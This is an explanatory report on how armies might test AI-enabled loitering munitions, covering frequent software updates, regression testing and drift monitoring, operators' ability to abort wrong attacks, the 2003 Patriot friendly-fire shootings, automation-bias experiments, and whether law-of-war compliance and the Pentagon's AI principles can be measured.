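The most important change for testers may be an update that lets a drone choose its own targets, though the airframe, camera and chip could all stay the same. Every earlier test would have measured how well the drone reached a target that a pilot had picked, so none would show which targets the drone picks itself.

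### A weapon updated every two weeks

Suppose version 1 of the loitering munition begins a three-month operational test on 1 January, and the developer releases an update every two weeks. Version 2 arrives on 15 January and version 7 on 26 March. When the test ends on 1 April, troops are using a version the testers have never flown. If the Army ran such tests back to back all year, it would fully test four of the year's 26 versions, and each would be out of date before its report appeared.

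The Army could freeze the software until the test ends, so that the report describes the weapon troops have. But the troops would miss six updates during those three months. On the cycle Bendett described, the enemy might change its defences one to six times in the same period.

Testing each version from scratch wouldn't solve the problem either. At ten flights a day, showing a reliability of 0.90 at 90% confidence would take 22 flights without a failure, or just over two days. But even two full weeks of testing, with 140 flights and no failures, would show a reliability of only about 0.98 at 95% confidence, and the result would arrive on the day the next version replaced the one tested.

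To claim more, testers have to use evidence from earlier versions. They need to argue that whatever produced the old result hasn't changed, that changes elsewhere can't affect that result, and that the old test conditions still resemble those in the field. Between versions 1 and 7, for example, the developer may have redesigned the operator's tablet screen, changed the radio settings and retrained the recognition model twice.

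| Evidence from version 1 | Does it apply to version 7? | Reason, or work still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The warhead destroys a tank | Yes | The warhead and fuse are the same, and flight records show that the munition still dives at the same speed and angle |
| The munition can fly for 40 minutes | Yes, after a check | The airframe and battery are the same, but engineers must measure whether the new model uses more power |
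| It works under a certain kind of jamming | No | The radio settings have changed, so testers repeat the jamming trials |
| It recognises 90% of tanks | No | Retraining has produced a different model, so testers need new scores and new flights |
| Operators can call off an attack in four seconds | No | The screen is different, and the new model may commit to an attack sooner |
| It made 22 flights without a failure | Only in part | The result depended on every component, so testers can count it as earlier evidence at a reduced weight |

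The claim that changing one part can't affect another is often the hardest to support. If the recognition model and the radio software share a chip, a larger model may slow down the radio. Engineers can make the claim more convincing by running the two on separate chips, or by measuring the radio's delays while the model runs at full load.

The same reasoning applies when a model is moved to a different drone. Ukrainian companies make stand-alone modules, with a chip, software and sometimes a camera, that fit many kinds of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A recognition score from a small quadcopter might apply to a winged drone if both fly at a similar height and vibrate in similar ways, but results for turning and diving would not.

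Small risks also add up. If each update has a 3% chance of introducing a serious fault that the checks miss, the chance of at least one such fault is 17% after six updates and 55% after 26. The Army has to judge this combined risk, even though each update may look too small to justify another test.

### Regression testing

Regression testing means repeating old tests on a new version to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. It is much faster than an operational test because computers can do most of it. Testers can run the new model on the independent test dataset overnight, then spend a few days on simulated flights with the real chip and a small number of live flights.

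When a model is updated, testers have to compare its results on individual cases as well as its average score. Suppose version 6 finds 90 of the 100 armoured vehicles in a test dataset and version 7 finds 92, because version 7 finds eight that version 6 missed but misses six that version 6 found. If all six were in snow, the Army shouldn't send the update to a unit in the mountains, even though the overall score rose. Eight gains against six losses could also easily be chance, so the higher score is weak evidence that version 7 is better overall.

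A regression test can only show that old problems haven't returned and old abilities haven't disappeared. If the enemy has started using a new kind of decoy that isn't in the dataset, a new version of the model may pass every test and then attack the decoy on its first mission. Testers therefore need to add new cases. They also need to replace some old ones, because a developer who gets a score every two weeks can gradually tune the model to the hidden test images without seeing them.

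### Monitoring and drift

Under the manual, testers should plan for monitoring after fielding. One method is drift detection, in which analysts compare records from the field with records from the test. Drift is a gradual change in the data a model receives or in how well it performs on that data.

Suppose the munition met tanks under nets on 5% of its test flights, but analysts find tanks under nets on 12 of the first 100 recorded combat flights. If the true rate were still 5%, they would see 12 or more less than 1% of the time, so the enemy has probably begun to use more nets. To find out whether this makes the munition perform worse, testers need to repeat the flights against tanks under nets and measure how often it misses.

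Changes in the munition's performance are harder to detect, because someone has to establish what it should have done. When the munition explodes, it destroys any recordings it hasn't transmitted, and it can't transmit while jammed. If it flies past a tank, there is no record of the mistake. Operators may report that it hit an armoured vehicle when it hit a lorry. Monitoring therefore works best if the Army recovers some munitions, compares their records with pictures from other drones, and includes flights with no data in the results.

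Field data can also lose their value as test evidence if the developer uses them for training. The Lupynis drone's neural network learned to recognise targets from hours of combat footage. Training on new footage is a sensible way to keep a model up to date, but testers need to set some of it aside for the independent test dataset before the developer sees it.

### Going back to an earlier version

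If a software update causes problems, the Army may want to revert to the previous version. This requires a stored copy that still works with the current radios and maps, and a way for soldiers to install it without sending every munition back to the factory. Testers should practise the whole procedure, because a unit that first tries it under fire may end up with munitions that don't start.

If version 7 attacks too many harmless vehicles, the Army can revert to version 6, but the battlefield has changed since version 6 was replaced. Version 6 may be safer, but it may also miss tanks with the cages that version 7 was trained to recognise, so its test results are no longer as good a guide as they were when the Army replaced it. Sometimes the best response is to stop using the munition until the developer has fixed it.

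The Army can limit the damage by giving each update to one unit first. If a fault affects one flight in 20, the first 60 flights have a 95% chance of revealing it. This is useful for finding navigation faults but a poor way to look for attacks on civilians, because the Army would discover the problem only after people had been killed.

### When to require a new operational test

Regression tests and monitoring can justify many routine updates, but not every change. The Army can write down in advance what will trigger a new operational test. If it waits until a change arrives, the people who want the update will have a strong reason to call it minor. For the munition, reasonable triggers might include:

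- a new class of target, or permission to attack without a working radio link;
- a retrained recognition model that loses more than a set number of previously correct cases;
- use in a season or type of terrain that the last test didn't cover;
- evidence that the enemy has changed its camouflage, decoys or jamming on a large share of missions;
- more unintended engagements in service than the agreed limit;
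- a set number of updates, or a set time, since the last operational test.

The last trigger covers changes that looked harmless individually. A new test doesn't always have to take three months. If only the terrain is new, testers can focus on the terrain and reuse the earlier warhead results.

### Can continuous testing replace the large test?

Supporters of continuous testing argue that a large test at the end comes too late to improve the weapon and certifies a version that will soon be replaced. They would rather involve testers and users from the start and have them test each version as it appears. For AI, CNAS similarly recommends that programme offices keep revising their performance measures with testers and operators, because good technical scores may not mean good performance on a mission.

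Existing policy doesn't consistently support this approach. In its December 2025 audit, GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with leading companies' methods and found them "not fully consistent". The companies involve testers early, test repeatedly, use detailed digital models of the product and keep asking users for feedback. Pentagon policy requires every programme to repeat cybersecurity tests, but it requires test plans to use an iterative process only for programmes on its software pathway. The two pathways that account for most spending on weapons have no general requirement for iterative testing. If the Army bought the munition through one of those pathways, its test plan wouldn't have to account for repeated updates, even if the software changed every two weeks.

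GAO also found no evidence that the eight programmes it examined had used these methods in their testing. Air Force testers described cases where it took an extra year of negotiation to get models and data from a contractor. A white paper by a Pentagon test official had proposed a continuous approach in March 2023, but the department hadn't adopted it in policy or practice.

The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Navy rejected a requirement for formal agreements on user feedback, saying its policy already required programmes to work with fleet operators. GAO didn't assess a November 2025 memo in which the Secretary ordered a more adaptable approach to testing and less test oversight.

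In 2026 GAO wrote that every month of delay leaves troops relying longer on older, less capable equipment. The argument against delay is stronger in Ukraine, where a drone that was excellent in January may be useless against the jamming used in April. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company that makes the Lupynis, told NPR that if Ukraine loses, there will be no way to argue about the ethics of AI.

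Opponents worry about who can still stop a bad weapon. A single operational test makes the programme wait for a report from someone outside it. If the Army instead makes 26 small decisions a year, each may look too minor to justify stopping, and the Army may have bought thousands of munitions by the time a pattern is clear. The alternative test pathway has this weakness because it does not require approval from the Director of the test office.

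Relying on users as testers doesn't solve this problem. Soldiers are good judges of whether a drone is easy to carry, starts in the cold and hits what they aim at. They are less likely to learn that it hit a family car ten kilometres away, and they may want to keep a weapon that protects them even if it sometimes makes such mistakes. The maker of the Lupynis tests its drones every day, which probably improves them, but it is still testing its own product. Ukrainian air defence officials say Russia has tried out autonomous drones on petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia. Such combat trials may teach Russian engineers a great deal, but they endanger the people who live there.

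The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because how often testers examine a weapon is a separate question from who can stop it. GAO's recommendations would bring testers in earlier and have them test more often, but would keep the operational test. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing and oversight rather than eliminate them, partly because troops won't use AI systems widely unless they trust them.

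The Army could release routine updates to the munition after regression tests, but would need outside approval for any change that meets a trigger. The outside body could also order a return to an earlier version or suspend use, so its refusal would apply to the munition that troops already have. The main weakness is that the programme office would usually decide whether an update was routine. To check those decisions, the outside body would need the raw data and enough engineers to examine a new version every two weeks.

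## How is human control over a weapon tested?

US Directive 3000.09 says that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but US policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Testers can't measure "appropriate levels" until they define the phrase more specifically.

With the loitering munition, an officer exercises judgment before launch by choosing the square and the time limit, and the operator does so afterwards by watching the tablet and calling off bad attacks. How well the operator does this depends on what the screen shows, what they were trained to expect and how many seconds they have. With the same software, an operator may do well with one munition in the morning and badly with four at the end of a night shift, so testing the software alone can't show that anyone controls the weapon.

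### What to measure

The Department of Defense manual leaves most of the detail to testers. It sets no pass marks for how well users must predict the weapon's behaviour or how fast they must react to surprises. Its list of measures includes workload, but it defines this as how much work the system can handle, not how much the operator can. Elsewhere it calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators without specifying which assessments to use.

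To measure how well operators can predict a munition's behavior, testers can pause a simulated flight and ask the operator what it will attack next. They can also give officers twenty maps, some with a village or a field full of harvesters, and ask where they would launch the munition. If the officers pick places where it did badly in earlier trials, then even with a good abort button, they don't understand the munition well enough to judge its use.

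To measure how often operators notice a wrong target, testers stage attacks on harmless vehicles. They have to mix these with attacks on real tanks, because an operator who aborted everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The share of wrong attacks also affects the result. If half the attacks in a test are wrong, the operator will be looking for mistakes, whereas in service a wrong attack might come once in fifty flights, after weeks without one. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance with automation that was constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving the recognition model could therefore make operators less likely to catch its mistakes. If one attack in fifty is wrong, testers need 2,000 flights to observe 40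 wrong attacks, so they have to do most of this work in simulators, preferably over long, monotonous shifts.

Testers should measure abort time from the moment the mistake becomes visible on the operator's tablet until the munition turns away. They then repeat the tests with more munitions, more radio traffic and operators who have slept less, to see how quickly the results get worse.

### A button that works and an operator who is too late

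Suppose a munition takes seven seconds from choosing a target to hitting it, and can't pull up in the last two, so an abort command must reach it within the first five. The video reaches the operator's tablet one and a half seconds late, and the command takes half a second to get back. The operator has three seconds to see that the target is a bus, decide to abort and press the button.

Engineers test the abort button 200 times, and the munition breaks off its attack every time. The zero-failure formula lets them claim with 95% confidence that the button works more than 98% of the time. Testers then put soldiers at the tablet and stage 40 attacks on harmless vehicles and 40 on tanks, mixed together, first with one munition per operator and then with four.

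| Result | One munition | Four munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks staged | 40 | 40 |
| Operator noticed and pressed the button | 30 | 18 |
| Operator pressed within three seconds | 12 | 4 |
| Operator aborted an attack on a real tank | 2 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

With one munition, the operators stopped 12 of 40 wrong attacks, or 30%, even though the button never failed. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 47%. If jamming also cuts the link on a fifth of missions, the rate drops from 30% to 24%.

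More training might help a little, but the design is the bigger problem. If the munition circled for another five seconds before diving, operators would have eight seconds instead of three. If everyone who noticed the mistake pressed within that time, they would stop 30 of the 40. But the extra five seconds would also give a real tank more time to reach cover.

The trials with four munitions may still be too easy. Four munitions over the same road will all see the same column at about the same time. If each instead chose a target at a random moment in its forty minutes, the chance of another munition choosing within six seconds of any given one would be only about 1.5%. Testers who bring out the targets one by one would never see how operators cope with four dives at once.

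### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented failure of this kind involves the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Its maker, Raytheon, has described it as having "automated operations" with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

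The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew sent a coded radio query, called IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply and fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. One was a fault in the Tornado's IFF, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't show. Another was the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which covered types used worldwide and was much too broad for Iraq.

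The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, twenty times as long as the munition's operator, but the extra time didn't help them much. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training hadn't focused on spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command put more weight on the IFF failure. It found no negligence and said the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

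On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after two batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. This time investigators found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but the public summary gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The military took more than 20 months to release the findings, as Ricks reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One crew followed the procedures and the others apparently didn't, so a test that only checks whether operators follow procedures wouldn't have been enough.

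The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot system as a whole. It judged the Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success, and warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly why the friendly-fire incidents happened. But it described the way crews operated the Patriot as "largely automatic" and said that operators were trained to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With perhaps millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths. The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which meant changing the software, displays and training.

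The Board noted that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises before the shootings, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Yet a missile test may include only targets that the crew is supposed to shoot. Two years after the shootings, the test office described five flight tests in *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, its Patriot report for fiscal year 2005. All five were against targets that represented missiles. The office said that evaluating a whole Patriot battalion required simulators loaded with realistic numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft", and recommended tests during large exercises with many types of aircraft.

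Some officers blamed the crews' habits. In 2004 the Army's chief of air defence artillery complained of a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", and asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), argues instead that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents, citing the Patriot shootings as one case. Both explanations could be right, though it is hard to blame soldiers for trusting a system the Army had trained them to trust. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis air-defence system and concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways, depending on their training and policies. The results of a test of human control are therefore specific to the service as well as the weapon.

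### Experiments on over-reliance

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automation automation bias. The opposite, rejecting a machine's good advice, is algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a partly hidden picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

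People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to defer to AI, but a lot seems to make them less willing. Switching is sensible when the advice is right, so these figures don't measure how often people made mistakes.

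Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Counting only rounds in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

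This is encouraging, but the cadets made only 20 such errors in total, and the two surveys were three years apart. The public also got 52% right in practice, close to chance, while the cadets got 77%, so the public had more reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they couldn't show that training caused it.

The paper also reports that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds analyzed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include many rounds in which the AI confirmed an answer that was already right, so nobody needed to switch.

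Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested. Soldiers who hear that the munition passed its operational test will probably question it less, even after an update or a change of season has made the test out of date.

### From students to crews

These experiments can't show how often the Army's operators would stop a wrong attack. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but the munition's operator sees the machine's choice first, and the attack goes ahead unless the operator objects. Kahn and colleagues note that their design couldn't measure failures to act, which is the error that matters most here. People taking a 12-minute survey also aren't exhausted or afraid, and no comrades die if they answer wrongly.

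Cadets are also not typical soldiers. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", but he thought similar training could reduce automation bias elsewhere. That is plausible, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was also fully trained, so what the training teaches matters more than its length. The experiments are most useful for deciding what to vary in a test, such as operators' knowledge of AI and what testers tell them about the weapon's record. To measure an actual abort rate, testers need soldiers from the units that will receive the munition, with the training those units will get.

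### Does a human check still help at machine speed?

Supporters of a human check can point to the Tornado, which a short delay would probably have saved. Critics reply that approval easily becomes a formality. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a bad recommendation and step in before it did harm. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* likewise argues that the main danger is people's over-reliance on these systems, not autonomy itself.

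A human check can also make things worse. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the Aegis system's correct identification of it as civilian.

Testers can measure much of what is in dispute. Suppose that in 1,000 flights the munition dives on 900 tanks and 20 harmless vehicles. At the rates in the table, an operator with one munition would save six of the harmless vehicles and let 45 tanks escape. An operator with four munitions would save two and let about 68 escape. The check is weak but useful with one munition, and close to a formality with four. The Army and its lawyers would have to decide how many escaped tanks to accept for each harmless vehicle saved. The operator may also save fewer vehicles than calculated here, because a vehicle that the model misclassifies as a tank may also look like one to a person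 viewing it on a small, blurred screen.

ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and wants the Pentagon to certify weapons before it awards the contract. The argument is right about features like the video delay, which depends on hardware, but less convincing about a hold before the weapon dives, which a software update could add. The Defense Science Board also thought the Army could still change how crews controlled the Patriot.

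No update will give a crew much time to act against a salvo of missiles. The useful human decisions are made earlier, when someone switches the weapon to automatic, and after the attack, when many friendly aircraft are overhead. Testers can stage the shift from attack to friendly traffic without warning and measure how long the crew takes to switch the weapon out of automatic.

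## Can compliance with law and ethics be tested?

Testers can measure much of the behaviour that lawful use of a weapon depends on, such as how often a loitering munition mistakes a tractor for a tank. But the law of war sets almost no numerical limits, so a test can produce an error rate without showing whether that rate is acceptable. Someone other than the testers has to decide that, and for some rules it isn't clear that there is anything to count.

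### What the law of war asks of an attacker

The most basic rule, distinction, requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Attackers must also take precautions to spare civilians, such as checking the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

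Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these rules. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic rules as customary law, which applies to every state.

The rules apply to people and governments, not machines. The munition can't commit a crime, but an officer who launches it over a crowded market can. Testers therefore look for behaviour that would let a careful officer use the munition lawfully:

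| Rule | Behaviour testers could look for | Who decides what is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | The munition dives on tanks and leaves tractors, buses and ambulances alone | The Army, with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering overseeing the choice of thresholds |
| Proportionality | It breaks off if it detects more people near the tank than the commander allowed | The commander, for each attack, and possibly a court afterwards |
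| Precautions | It checks the target again before diving and turns away if a bus arrives | The commander and military lawyers, because the law asks for whatever is "feasible" |

### Distinction when tanks are rare

Distinction is the easiest of these rules to measure, because a tank is a military objective and a tractor normally isn't. But when tanks are rare, most of what the munition flags can be harmless, as the earlier example with 1,000 pictures showed. If 1 in every 100 objects is a tank, even a better model that finds 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will be wrong in about half of its identifications. Among 10,000 objects, it will find 95 of the 100 tanks and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 other objects.

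Only 1% of the same model's identifications would be wrong over a battlefield that civilians have left, where half the objects are tanks. If an officer then moves the munition to farmland, its score for distinction on the battlefield no longer applies.

The developer can make the model more cautious by raising the level of certainty required to classify an object as a tank. If the stricter setting finds 80% of tanks and wrongly flags 0.1% of other objects, the munition correctly identifies 80 tanks, misses 20 instead of five, and mistakes about 10 other objects for tanks. Testers can measure how both settings perform. The law doesn't specify which one the Army must use, although the duty to take feasible precautions favours the stricter one.

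For 95% of its tank identifications to be correct without missing any more tanks, the model could wrongly flag only five of the 9,900 other objects, or about one in 2,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to run it on about 6,000 varied harmless objects, and it would have to flag none of them. They could realistically run that many trials with pictures, but not with staged dives.

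An object that the munition wrongly identifies as a tank may be civilian, but it may also be a rock or an enemy supply lorry that the Army may lawfully attack. To measure distinction, testers must record each object's legal status as well as the model's label for it. An attack on a civilian doesn't always break the law, because soldiers who make an honest and reasonable mistake usually commit no violation. But if a test report shows that half the munition's identifications over farmland are wrong, a commander who has read it will struggle to argue that destroying a tractor there was a reasonable mistake.

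### Surrender, wounds and disguise

The law also protects enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, as long as they don't resume fighting or try to escape. A tank crew might climb out with their hands up while the engine is still running. The tank remains a lawful target but the crew no longer is, so the munition should turn away at least until they have moved off.

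There doesn't seem to be an agreed set of test cases for compliance with law and ethics. Testers could stage 200 scenes with actors, film them from the air and ask five military lawyers whether the crew in each scene has surrendered. If the lawyers agree on 130 scenes, testers can score the munition on those, but these will mostly be the easy ones. The other 70 have no right answer to score against. A man lying beside a rifle may be wounded, hiding or taking aim, and a blurred picture from 300 metres up may not show which.

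The enemy can also exploit any signal the munition classifies as surrender. If it spares every tank with a white sheet on the turret, crews who are still fighting will soon carry white sheets. Feigning surrender in order to attack is a war crime, but testers can't assume that nobody will do it. They would have to report how often the munition attacks crews who have surrendered and how often it spares crews who are still fighting, and a commander would have to decide what balance between the two errors to accept.

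Labelling is harder still when fighters dress as civilians or civilians carry weapons, as a shepherd may do to guard his flock. Governments also disagree about when a civilian who helps an armed group loses protection, and for how long. The loitering munition avoids much of this difficulty because it targets armoured vehicles, which few civilians drive. A munition that targeted people would have no similarly reliable feature to detect, so its testers would have to build most of the test set from disputed cases.

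### Precautions

Testers can check some precautions on a range. For example, they could tow an empty bus towards a target tank while a munition with an inert warhead is diving at it. If the bus comes within 30 metres of the tank while there is still time to pull up, the munition should turn away. If it does so on 59 dives out of 59, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time.

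They would still have to justify the 30 metres and the 5%. A precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. Suppose a better camera would cut the failure rate to 1% but double the price, so the battalion would get half as many munitions. Testers can report both figures, but lawyers and commanders would have to decide whether the law requires the better camera, and they may well disagree.

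Many precautions are decisions that people make before launch, such as warning a village, using a different weapon or waiting until a market has closed, so the Army has to test the battalion's planning staff along with the munition. Testers could give the staff a map, a list of targets and an intelligence report that a school bus crosses the square at eight each morning, then see what time they launch. The operator's ability to call off an attack is also a precaution, and testers can measure it in the abort trials described earlier.

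### Why proportionality is hard to score

Suppose a tank is 20 metres from a farmhouse where four people live. If the tank is about to break through a defensive line, many lawyers might accept the risk to the family of attacking it. If its engine has failed and the crew is waiting for a tow, few would. The munition's camera would show the same picture in both cases, because the difference lies in the commander's plans and in intelligence that the munition doesn't have.

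There is no standard way to weigh a destroyed tank against civilian lives, and the treaty doesn't say what ratio is excessive. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian harm. Testers would therefore have no agreed set of correct decisions to score a weapon against. They couldn't judge by results either, because the legality of an attack depends on what the attacker could reasonably have expected at the time, so a decision to attack may have been wrong even if nobody was hurt in the trial.

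Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that the commander does the weighing before launch, so the munition doesn't have to. The commander turns the conclusion into limits, for instance to attack only armoured vehicles, only in this square and during these forty minutes, and not to dive if the camera detects anyone within 50 metres. Armed forces already give soldiers such limits, called rules of engagement. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues note in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an undated paper on scoring these weapons, that the military develops the rules with its lawyers and that they must comply fully with the law of war. The rules are also much more definite than the law, so testers can stage situations just inside and just outside each limit and count the violations.

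This is a good answer for circumstances the commander could foresee. It is weaker if the situation changes while the munition is circling. The enemy battalion might surrender after ten minutes. Destroying one of its tanks would then gain almost nothing, but the strike would still be within every limit. A shorter flight would reduce this risk. The limit on people nearby also works only for people the camera can detect, which excludes the family in the farmhouse.

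Lawyers also disagree about what counts as the attack when a weapon chooses its own target. If the attack is the launch, a commander can weigh the harm once, for everything the munition might hit. If each dive at a target is a separate attack, someone has to weigh the harm again when the target appears, although autonomous weapons are designed to make that second judgment unnecessary.

Testing can still inform the commander's judgement, even though it can't score it. If trials show that the munition attacks a harmless vehicle on about one flight in 200, a commander can expect around five such attacks from 1,000 launches and weigh them against the number of tanks the launches are likely to destroy.

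### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires governments to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts similar reviews under its own policy. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires lawyers to complete a preliminary review before development and a second review before fielding.

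The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a particular military objective. Testers can answer the last question for a rifle by firing it at a target and measuring the spread. For the munition, the answer depends on what its model recognises and where the Army sends it, so the lawyers need error rates for each kind of terrain as well as an average.

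A weapon that passes legal review can still be used unlawfully. Lawyers could approve the munition because it works well on a battlefield that civilians have left, even though using it over a town would be unlawful. They could also attach conditions, such as a ban on using it where civilian vehicles are common. Testers could then work out how common those vehicles must be for the ban to apply, but only after the lawyers had said what share of wrong identifications they would accept.

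Retraining the model can change the error rates that the lawyers relied on. It therefore makes sense to repeat the legal review whenever a change, such as a new class of target, calls for a new operational test. Outsiders can seldom check whether this happens, because governments rarely publish their reviews.

### The Pentagon's five principles

The Pentagon has added ethical principles of its own to the legal rules. It adopted them in February 2020, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of October 2026. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For the munition, testers could interpret them like this:

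| Principle | What it asks for | What testers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgement and care, and remain answerable for the AI | Whether records show who chose the square, the time limit and the target class |
| Equitable | Developers take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Whether the munition flags harmless vehicles more often in one region than in another |
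| Traceable | Staff understand the technology and can audit its data and design | Whether an engineer can work out from the records why it attacked a particular vehicle |
| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety and effectiveness in them | How often it makes errors in each type of terrain the Army has approved |
| Governable | People can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or switch off the system | Whether it stops at the boundary and obeys an abort command |

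Reliability and governability are the easiest principles to test, and a competent tester would check most of what they cover even if the principles didn't exist. Responsibility depends mainly on how the Army organises its staff. An inspector could learn a good deal about that from the paperwork, but little from a flight test.

To test a model against the equitable principle, testers would first have to choose a measure of equality, because the principle doesn't define one. Suppose a model finds 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 1% of other objects in each of two districts. If 1% of objects in the first district are tanks and 10% in the second, about half of its tank identifications are wrong in the first and only 9% in the second. If the developer adjusts the model until those shares of wrong identifications match, the model will no longer wrongly flag the same share of other objects in each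 district, unless it also finds fewer tanks in one of them.

The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate all five principles, but judgements of effectiveness and suitability need only be "informed by" the results. It sets no pass mark, so a munition could do badly on traceability and still be judged effective. The manual refers testers to a separate toolkit for specifics and leaves the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to issue guidance on turning the principles into requirements that testers can use.

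### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has proposed building the legal limits into the weapon. In a 2009 book based on research for the Army, he described an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out.

The governor compares each proposed attack with a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies, for instance because the target is in a cemetery, or if there is no positive reason to attack, such as an order to destroy convoys in that zone. Otherwise, it estimates how much the available weapons would harm civilians and their property from different release positions, and looks for the least harmful option that would still destroy the target. It blocks the attack if even that option would do more harm than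 the target's importance allows.

Arkin and Wagner's paper reuses a scenario from the book. A drone that may attack only inside certain zones finds an enemy convoy in one of them. A hospital is close by to the west, an apartment building is to the north and a stationary taxi is to the south. Testers could vary the distances and check whether the governor keeps the blast away from the hospital. The governor's rules are explicit, so it is easier to test than a neural network, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it follows them.

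But the scenario begins after the drone has correctly identified the convoy. If half the drone's identifications were wrong, as in the farmland example, the governor could apply its rules correctly to a tractor that the drone had misidentified. A person also has to judge how much harm would be proportionate for each target and enter that limit as a number, which the governor then enforces.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, argues that sensors can't reliably tell fighters from civilians, and that nobody has defined a civilian in terms a programmer could code. He accepts that a computer could help choose the least harmful way to attack, but he thinks deciding whether the attack is worth the harm is a much harder problem that calls for human judgement.

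The philosopher Peter Asaro objects on principle, arguing that the decision to kill requires a person to consider the particular case and that governments shouldn't delegate it to an automated process. Good test results could weaken Sharkey's objection about sensors, at least for tanks in open country, but not Asaro's, which would apply even to a munition that never made a mistake.

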